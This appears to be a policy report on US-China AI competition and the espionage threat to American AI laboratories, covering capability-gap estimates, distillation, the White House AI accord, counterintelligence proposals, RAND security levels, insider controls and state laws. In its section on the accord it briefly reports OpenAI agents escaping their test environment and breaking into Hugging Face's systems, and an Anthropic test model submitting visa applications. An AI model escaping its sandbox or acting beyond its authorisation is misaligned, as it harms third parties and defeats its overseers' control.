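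Bessent could be right, since a country has an interest in rules for a technology that its rival has and it lacks. But nobody can check what Beijing would have done if it had been ahead, and he was defending his own administration's policy. China also has reasons to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals, whoever builds them, and it wants American chips. At the time of the summit, the United States had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, though Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals. It is hard to tell how much American bargaining power came from better models and how much from the chips.

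According to Lawder, the two sides planned to use the summit to set up a protocol of best practices for keeping "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. The protocol would not have limited state espionage, so both countries' intelligence services could have supported it without giving anything up.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Researchers usually measure the lead in months. They take the best Chinese model and ask how long ago an American company released one that was equally good.

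The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published its method. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then borrowed a technique that psychologists developed for exams. The technique estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each problem, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

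P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals the model's ability. That chance approaches 100% as problems get easier and zero as they get harder.

On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a problem, so GPT-5.5 would solve a problem about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek had an even chance of solving it. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind.

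The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is probably better, because it chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on the answers. Even DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

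Other estimates are in the same range. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many tests to compare the best Chinese and American models over time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on hacking tasks alone. In July, CAISI (2026) also assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which came out two months after the DeepSeek tests.

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
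|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, June 2026, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, June 2026, hacking only | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and the best closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI based its two figures for GLM-5.2 on the release dates of the American models that GLM-5.2 matched. AISI's lower figure is for short hacking tasks, and its higher one is for long attacks on simulated networks. Chinese models were therefore closer to American ones at finding and exploiting single flaws than at running a whole operation. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. The Decoder's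 *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported AISI's warning that this leaves defenders less time to prepare.

A single release can still give a misleading impression. Moonshot AI said in July that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them at hacking. It scored 32.2 percent on a test of writing exploits, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Three weeks later, Z.AI said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety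 work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The September finding that Z.AI's model had matched Mythos Preview after five months implies a gap of about that length in cybersecurity, in line with what AISI and CAISI had measured in the summer. This is less dramatic than the House Homeland Security Committee made it sound when it concluded from the finding that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind." It is more worrying that the Chinese model was free to download, whereas Anthropic had restricted its own.

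Some outlets give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look very small. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run China Daily was reporting about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures can't be converted into months. If one model scores 90 on a test and another scores 87, the gap is about 3 percent, but closing it might take a week or a year.

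Nobody knows whether the gap will keep shrinking. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested in its article on DeepSeek V4 that it might be widening, because American companies use AI to develop their next models faster. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. All the measurements leave out unreleased models, so the lead inside American laboratories may be longer than the public one.

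### An illustration: the effective lead

The following example uses invented numbers to show why a lead that rivals can copy may be shorter than it looks. Suppose China would need L months to match an American advance by its own work, and could copy the advance after d months. It would have the advance by whichever route was quicker, so

effective lead = the smaller of L and d

With L = 8 and d = 2, the effective lead is two months. If American companies worked fast enough to double L to 16, the effective lead would still be two months, because China would keep copying. If L stayed at 8 but better security made copying take four months, the effective lead would double to four months. Further security improvements would stop helping once d passed eight months, because China would have caught up on its own by then.

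In this example, the United States gains nothing by spending more on speed but doubles its lead by spending on security. Clayton's argument holds only if copying is slow or difficult.

The real world is probably somewhere in between. The measured gaps of four to eight months already include whatever copying Chinese companies do, so they are estimates of the effective lead, not of L. If China could copy everything in two months, testers would have found a gap of about two months. L could be much longer than eight months, but nobody has measured it.

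tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, try to separate the two. They divide Chinese capability into a "homegrown" part, which comes from the country's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If Chinese developers mostly copy, they would soon run out of new things to copy and would slow down too. If they mostly rely on their own work, they would catch up.

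The simple formula also fails in several ways. One is that it ignores partial copying. Thieves rarely get everything, and distillation also captures only part of an advance. Suppose China can copy 60 percent of an advance after two months but needs eight months to work out the other 40 percent itself. The average delay is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 months. Doubling L from 8 to 16 months raises the average delay to 7.6 months, so speed matters again.

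A shortage of chips also lengthens the lead. If a rival company obtains a model's weights after two months but needs five more to gather enough chips to serve its customers, the commercial lead is seven months. An intelligence agency needs to run only a few copies of the model, so it would not have to wait for more chips, and the lead in espionage would be only two months.

Engineers learn a lot from failed experiments, and a rival does not get those lessons by copying a finished model. A rival that relies on copying therefore falls behind again if the American company finds and stops the leak. Z.AI missed a release date in November after American companies had got better at blocking distillation, which suggests that this can happen.

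The value of d also depends on the method. Distillation can begin only when the copier has access to a model, so Anthropic delayed it by holding back Mythos Preview. Holding back a model would not stop an employee with a hidden recorder, who might learn about the model months before anyone outside the company could use it.

### Being the main target

A country with the best AI companies should expect the most spying on them, because they have the secrets that spies want. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, a firm that sells companies intelligence about state-backed threats, as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider profits from such worries, but he is probably right about the leading AI companies. On this view, Clayton had the relationship backwards on CNBC,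 because leadership attracts espionage.

His supporters could reply that falling behind would be worse. Foreign spies would still be interested in American defence plans, trade negotiations and personal data, and they would have better tools than the people trying to stop them. This is a convincing argument against giving up the lead, but it doesn't show that a bigger lead would reduce the theft of AI secrets. It also suggests that security spending should grow along with the lead.

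### Speed at the expense of security

Good security slows research down. A company might let only a few people read its training code, keep its most sensitive work on computers without internet access, and check its meeting rooms for microphones. Managers who think a competitor is catching up will be tempted to put these precautions off until after the next release.

A comfortable lead could help, because a company that is eight months ahead can spend one of those months on security. But the eight-month lead is for the United States as a whole, and American AI companies also compete with one another. A company whose nearest American rival is a few weeks behind can spend only those weeks on security without losing its lead. If the government tells them all to win the global race, it gives each of them another reason to hurry.

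Competition pushes companies to guard some things, since they want to keep their methods from American and foreign rivals. But a company suffers only part of the harm when a foreign government steals its model. If that government uses the model to spy on hospitals or the army, the company doesn't pay for the damage, so it will probably spend less on security than would be best for the country.

### Old systems and everyday use

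The second step of the argument, that the stronger AI has the advantage, is weakest where a target has not fixed basic security flaws. If a county leaves a well-known flaw in its records system, a hacker can get in with a cheap model, even if a laboratory in San Francisco has one twice as good. Artex users often managed with cheap Chinese models. Better AI could make the county's repairs cheaper, but a national lead does not give the county the money or staff to carry them out.

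Having the best models also doesn't mean that people use them. Even American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models. The food delivery company DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese models, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*. The House Homeland Security Committee compared this with the spread of cheap Huawei equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks.

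The comparison is only partly fair, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending anything to China. But the committee also warned that Chinese models may behave in ways ordinary tests miss, and that their origin is hard to trace once someone has adapted and renamed them.

Efforts to protect the lead can add to the problem. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take two of its best models offline worldwide. Five Democratic senators wrote in August that such unpredictability would drive customers to foreign models, including Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that cost and the freedom to adapt the models mattered more, though he agreed that the unpredictability made things worse. He added that China might be unpredictable too, because its officials were reportedly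 considering whether to bar foreigners from its most advanced models.

### Rivalry and agreements

A race may also make it harder for the United States and China to agree on limits to AI. If American officials say they aim to win, Beijing has reason to see any proposed limit as an attempt to keep China in second place. It may then reject the limit, or agree to it and cheat. Each government would also be reluctant to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories, because they could learn secrets that spies would want.

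Bessent would answer that the lead brought China to negotiate. The broader point that rivals can make deals has some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while competing in almost everything and continuing to spy on each other. The closest precedent for an agreement about espionage is less encouraging. In 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

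Even if both governments honored that deal, it would leave a lot out, because it did not ban spying for national security and a government can describe almost any theft of advanced AI as serving that purpose. An agreement would probably work better on narrower questions, such as keeping powerful hacking models away from criminals, because both governments lose when criminals have them. By September the United States and China were both voicing concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

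### Speed, security, agreements or resilience

Clayton and Bessent put speed first, though neither opposed security. Bessent said he wanted "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", and Clayton spoke of hardening infrastructure. They treated the lead as what makes safety and security possible. Their argument is most convincing if American advances are hard to copy and the government uses each head start to fix weaknesses.

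People who would put security first assume the opposite, that copying determines the length of the lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer want to address distillation first because they think it has a large effect on Chinese models and is relatively easy to fix. They also want American companies to be able to slow down for safety and security work even without a deal with China, and slowing down would be much riskier if Chinese companies could easily catch up. The House committees recommended acting against illicit copying and sharing information about threats, but also building cheap American open-weight models.

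Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state tried to gain AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction. They still want the United States to compete, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue groups. Clayton's argument does not account for the possibility that a bigger lead provokes more hostile action. Espionage also has a useful role in the *Superintelligence Strategy* proposal, because governments can only deter a project they know about. But relying on espionage is risky, since a government could misread what its spies find and attack a harmless project.

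ThreatBeat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic has proposed a global agreement on how countries might slow AI development, with a way to verify that competitors comply. If it worked, countries would feel less pressure to hurry and might gain less from stealing. Verification is the hard part, because a better training method may be a few lines of code, which is harder to detect than missiles that satellites can photograph.

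Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on who is ahead. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' capabilities, and that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For espionage, resilience would include replacing old systems, keeping less sensitive data and limiting what an intruder can reach after breaking in. These measures work against Chinese, Russian and criminal hackers, whether or not the United States keeps its lead. They do less to protect an AI company's secrets, because a company can restore a damaged system from a backup but can't take back a training method once a rival has learned it.

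## What have the government and AI companies done to guard against espionage?

By early December 2026, the US government had issued warnings about thefts of AI technology, imposed sanctions over one theft and arrested suspects, but it had required little of the companies that own the technology. The White House accord and Clayton's task force both deal mainly with AI models that misbehave rather than espionage. The leading companies have tightened security voluntarily, but their published standards have mostly been designed to stop criminals, not an all-out effort by a foreign intelligence service.

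### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy "frontier" models, the most capable ones:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks involving cybersecurity and biological or chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack other systems.
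2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

None of the four layers covers theft of the model. The accord mentions cybersecurity, but seemingly as a danger the model might pose to others. A company could have excellent controls on its model's behaviour and still keep the weights on a poorly protected server.

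The signers' priorities reflect that summer's events. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Other laboratories then reported tens of thousands of incidents, by one count, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. The OpenAI recorder was not yet public when the executives met.

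*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the signatories agreed the text. This would matter a lot if the accord covered theft, because both companies run data centres that hold other developers' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A spy who wanted Claude's weights might try Amazon instead of Anthropic.

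The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) found no stated way to hold a company liable for breaking it, and quoted Musk as saying the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the text leaves open whether to turn the four steps into law later. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that an audit would not stop incidents, but that companies cannot simply ignore such codes when calls for regulation are growing.

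The accord also had no timetable until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies have now agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could also examine how a company protects its weights, if the company asked them to. They would add to the number of outsiders with access to sensitive systems, so the companies will need to vet them.

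### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton's task force is senior enough to act on espionage. Besides Clayton and his three vice chairs, its members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice advises it from outside the government. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

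Under its charter, which Riley quotes, the task force is to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing overregulation. That wording covers the half of Clayton's CNBC warning that concerns attackers who use AI, such as a North Korean hacker who writes fraudulent job offers with a chatbot. The other half concerns theft of AI technology, such as an engineer copying a company's training code, which may not involve using AI. The task force could read its charter broadly enough to include such theft, but the quoted wording does not require it to.

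The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the period began when the members adopted the charter on 15 October, so it ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton has promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities by then. Riley wrote that the report will also cover how the government handles security breach disclosures and how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. The separate risk report from the president's science advisers does not list espionage among its three topics.

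One of the task force's three subcommittees works with private companies on critical infrastructure. The other two probably handle two projects that Stan also described, a working group on the accord and a system for AI companies to report incidents. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were to run the working group, but Clayton has since become acting cyber director and now seems to hold both jobs. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is building the reporting system.

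Michael's system is the part of the plan most likely to help against spies. According to Stan, it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. If "breaches" includes break-ins at the AI companies themselves, the government could compare the companies' reports, though it would still miss any theft that nobody noticed. For example, if OpenAI and Google each reported a failed login from the same rented server, neither would learn much from its own report, but an analyst with both could see that somebody was trying several companies.

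It also began as a response to misbehaving models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 October that the White House had acted after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

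"Mandate" may be too strong a word. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. The administration buys AI and controls exports, so it can pressure companies that don't report, but the task force has not announced a new law that would punish them.

### What the task force has done since

In November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report cyberattacks that use AI. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, noted that the timing was awkward because the law on sharing cyber information was due to expire in December. That law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical details of an attack with the government or each other. Clayton was asking companies to share more, but their lawyers might advise them to share less if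 the law lapsed.

The task force also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the news page of Emergent, which sells AI software. This approach is milder than the October warning and makes sense when the company is at fault. It would probably do less to encourage reports of espionage, where the company is the victim and may have other reasons to keep quiet.

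Other parts of the government took the most direct measures against theft. Michael Kratsios wrote the April memo on distillation, three security agencies published the September advisory, and the State Department imposed the October sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft from Google. The memo and the advisory may help companies recognise the next campaign, and the sanctions may deter some buyers of stolen secrets, but none of them requires AI companies to adopt any security measures.

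Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but safety, security and public trust require companies to work with the government. This cooperation is especially necessary against espionage, because an AI company can test its own model for dangerous behaviour but cannot read a foreign intelligence service's messages to find out whether the company is a target.

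### What former officials told Congress

The House Intelligence Committee heard similar advice on 21 July, a week before the Senate confirmed Clayton. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, would now be looking at frontier AI companies. DiMolfetta reported that Cilluffo wanted the agencies to "rethink counterintelligence" because the government no longer holds all the secrets that matter.

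H.R. McMaster, who was national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because the fight against terrorism after the September 2001 attacks took resources away from tracking China's efforts to place people inside American firms. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, wanted stricter enforcement against chip smuggling and criticised the Trump administration for easing chip exports to China. Seth Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, said many individual states are poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying.

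The witnesses had served presidents of both parties and agreed on the main point, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss as partisan. But they were outsiders by then, and they gave only a general judgment in public. DiMolfetta's report of the hearing gives no figures for how many counterintelligence officers work on AI companies or how many are needed.

DiMolfetta compared AI with quantum computing. Recent executive orders assigned the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies. The White House had told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but it had not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework for it. This is probably the clearest evidence that the government had neglected the problem, since it had already issued such orders for a technology with far fewer users.

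The most detailed proposals came at a later hearing of the same committee. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, named hacking, insiders and industrial-scale distillation as three threats to AI laboratories. He proposed that the government share classified intelligence about threats, help vet and investigate people, and respond quickly to incidents. In return, the laboratories would meet "serious standards" for access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response.

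Feith also wanted the agencies to recognise when a small company becomes important enough for foreign spies to target, which he called crossing a "counterintelligence threshold". For example, a startup's device might suddenly work, and the Chinese government may notice before the US government does. Under his plan, the US government would first offer such a company a named contact, threat briefings and voluntary security checks. It could impose stronger obligations if the company received classified information or sensitive contracts.

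Feith's evidence is weaker than his plan. He opened with an imagined war over Taiwan in which China uses a model stolen from an American laboratory, and said "pieces" of each such scenario had already happened. But no theft of a leading model has been publicly confirmed, and Ding's conviction for economic espionage, which Feith also cited, no longer stands. The plan does not depend on either example, though. If laboratories are likely targets and cannot match a state's resources, it is sensible to agree in advance who will help them.

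He recommended building counterintelligence into any federal framework for frontier AI. The accord's four layers do not include it.

### Staff and budgets

The public cannot tell how much the government spends on protecting AI companies from spies, because the government publishes the total of the main intelligence budget but not how much of it goes to counterintelligence.

The available staffing figures mostly show declines. Gabbard's plan would have cut ODNI by nearly half. CISA, the agency that helps companies defend their networks, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Figures that Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025 showed nearly a quarter of the FBI's agents working on immigration. Some of those agents may have since returned to other work, and an agency can protect its counterintelligence teams while it cuts elsewhere. Still, at least some of this has probably affected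 the work McMaster was talking about.

The agencies' public replies have been general. FBI Director Kash Patel called the work a high priority and Clayton promised to assess resources for cyber threats, but neither gave a number. The FBI did have some success in the OpenAI case, where it arrested Alfozan before he could leave the country.

### RAND's five security levels

People who discuss how well AI companies protect their models often use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after identifying 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting a software flaw to bribing an employee or breaking into a building. Each level on the scale is a set of protections that should probably defeat a certain class of attacker.

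| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough cost of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs who try well-known tricks | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

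Levels 4 and 5 differ in how determined the attacking state is. A capable intelligence service runs many operations a year and gives most of them a limited budget, so it may give up on a well-defended company and try another. It will put far more money and people into the few targets its leaders care about most. Level 4 protects a company from such a service only while the company is not among those targets, and the leading AI companies may well be among them.

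RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time, and thought a company would need years of work and help from the national security agencies to reach it. This supports Feith's argument for a bargain with the government, since a company could not have reached level 5 just by spending more.

The resource estimates in the table are now out of date. An attack that needed ten skilled people for several months in 2024 may need fewer people now that AI agents do much of the work. If so, protections built to stop a criminal group in 2024 may stop only a weaker group today, and a company has to keep improving them to maintain the same level of security.

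The scale also covers only model weights. A company could meet level 5 and still have an employee pass on its training methods from memory, or have someone record its conversations with a microphone.

### What the companies say they meet

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. It did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The protection it claimed roughly meets RAND's level 3 for outside hackers but falls short of it for insiders, whom RAND included at that level.

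Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used RAND's scale in its 2025 safety framework to make recommendations for the whole industry. It recommended level 2 for models that could help people carry out serious cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. As Google DeepMind argued, one company's security protects much less if its rivals leave similar models unprotected, because a spy needs only one good model.

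OpenAI uses its own categories. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had moved some technology to offline computers, put fingerprint locks on certain rooms and blocked internet connections unless staff had specifically approved them. Some of these measures followed DeepSeek's release that January of a competing model, which OpenAI suspected relied on distillation.

All these statements come from the companies themselves and date from 2025, so their security may have improved since. No public body certifies that a company has reached a RAND level. Companies can justify being vague whether or not their security is good, because publishing too much detail would help attackers. An outside auditor with access to a company's systems could determine whether it has reached a given level, and would only need to publish the result.

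### Controls on insiders

Unlike a hacker, a dishonest employee doesn't have to break into the company. AI companies use four main methods to limit what one such employee can do.

**Limiting access** to the weights leaves fewer people for a spy to recruit. As a made-up example, suppose one employee in a thousand would agree to steal for a foreign government in a given year. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With 50 people, it is about 5 percent. Anthropic said in 2025 that two people must approve access to its weights, so a spy would have to recruit both or deceive one of them.

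A company can record who opens which files and look for unusual behaviour. It can also limit how fast data leaves its secure systems, another control that Anthropic described in 2025. Copying a 3-terabyte model over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second would take less than seven hours. A cap of one megabyte per second would stretch that to about 35 days, giving the company a good chance of noticing. The cap would not protect algorithmic secrets, because a page of notes would still leave in a fraction of a second.

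AI companies limit what staff can learn to the projects they work on. OpenAI called its version "information tenting", according to the Financial Times. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues the company had cleared for it. If the allegations against Alfozan are true, he got around this kind of barrier by recording meetings he had no right to attend.

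Companies vet people before hiring them and sometimes again later. Feith said they should look for signs such as undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, while protecting civil liberties and openness. A private company can check a candidate's employment history but cannot search intelligence files, so Feith wanted the government to help. AI laboratories have also hired former intelligence officers to run vetting programmes.

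The OpenAI case shows that these methods have to work together. An engineer allegedly entered a room he had no permission to use, and the footage of him nearby apparently alerted no one until somebody found the device. A lock that opened only for people with a booking might have protected the room better than any of the recordings.

### What security costs

Compartmentalization probably slows research more than the other controls do, because researchers often solve a problem by hearing how another team solved a similar one. The leading laboratories also compete for the same few hundred people, some of whom would rather work somewhere with fewer security restrictions.

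Monitoring can also harm innocent staff. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom work for a foreign government, and its software flags 90 percent of spies and only 2 percent of everyone else. Even software this accurate would flag about 40 innocent people along with the two spies. A company that treated everyone flagged as a suspect would be wrong about 19 times out of 20. A quiet second check would do little harm to people flagged by mistake, but an accusation could end their careers.

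AI companies that shortened the list by concentrating on people from certain countries would be suspecting a large share of their best researchers. MacroPolo, a research group, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who might spy. A company that screened for ties to the four countries Clayton named would have had no special reason to look at a Saudi engineer. Ahmad Abouammo, who passed Twitter users' data to Saudi officials, was an American citizen. US law generally forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, with some exceptions for national security work.

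Ignoring foreign ties altogether would also be a mistake. Chinese law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, and an employee with parents in China may face pressure that colleagues without family there do not. The fairest approach is probably to look for conduct that would be concerning in any employee, such as holding a secret second job or making large downloads before resigning, both of which Ding did. Companies can also give employees someone to call when a foreign official approaches them, so that those most exposed to pressure can get help without being treated as suspects.

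### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018, under Attorney General Jeff Sessions, to give priority to fighting Chinese trade-secret theft and economic espionage. It ended the programme in February 2022.

MIT Technology Review built a database of the cases in 2021 because the department had not published a complete list. The magazine found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both trade-secret theft and theft for a foreign government. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then.

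Many cases concerned university researchers, and most of these were about undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets. Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, after concluding that they could not prove it. Prosecutors won others, including the case against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted of lying about his Chinese funding.

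The initiative's defenders note that many of the defendants were in China and never came to court, so the low share of convictions is a poor measure of the quality of the evidence. The programme also caught real spies, such as Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who tried to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, said he had seen no evidence that prejudice had driven its prosecutions. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive the initiative.

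Olsen ended it partly because, he said, grouping the cases under the name of one country had helped create a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The program also frightened many researchers. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, Yu Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The scientists who responded may be more fearful than average, and many who think about leaving may stay. But if even a few of the best went to Chinese laboratories, they would take more knowledge with them than most thieves could.

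AI companies can learn from the difference between the initiative's successful and unsuccessful cases. Prosecutors did well when they started with evidence of theft, as they did with Xu, but badly when they started with a person's connections and looked for an offence.

### What the law requires

Most of the measures described so far are voluntary. A few laws require companies to secure their models, though the companies mostly set their own standard.

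| Measure | Does it cover theft? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No |
| Task force's incident reporting | Perhaps, if it includes break-ins at AI companies | Doubtful, with no new law behind it |
| RAND's security levels | Yes, for weights | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for weights | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, along similar lines | Yes, from January 2027 |
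| European Union's AI Act | Yes, for models and the systems that hold them | Yes, for the most powerful models offered in the EU |

SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", which covers employees as well as hackers. A developer that doesn't follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by promising only modest protection and providing it. Companies may also redact details that would endanger their security or trade secrets.

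The law's reporting rule also has a gap for espionage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it to read stolen documents, the developer might not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

The law's definition of a frontier model could also leave out some valuable models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. Spies would want the best model regardless of how much computation it took to train. Anthropic would still have duties under the law for any model above the threshold.

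New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to report the theft of weights when the theft raised the risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, so it may have a similar gap, though it requires faster reports, within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act covers models trained with less computation. It requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk.

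Other laws give companies reasons to be careful without telling them how. Information counts as a trade secret under federal law only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, so prosecutors may be unable to charge the thief if the company was careless. Publicly traded companies, such as Google and Meta, must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Attorney General can delay the announcement to protect national security.

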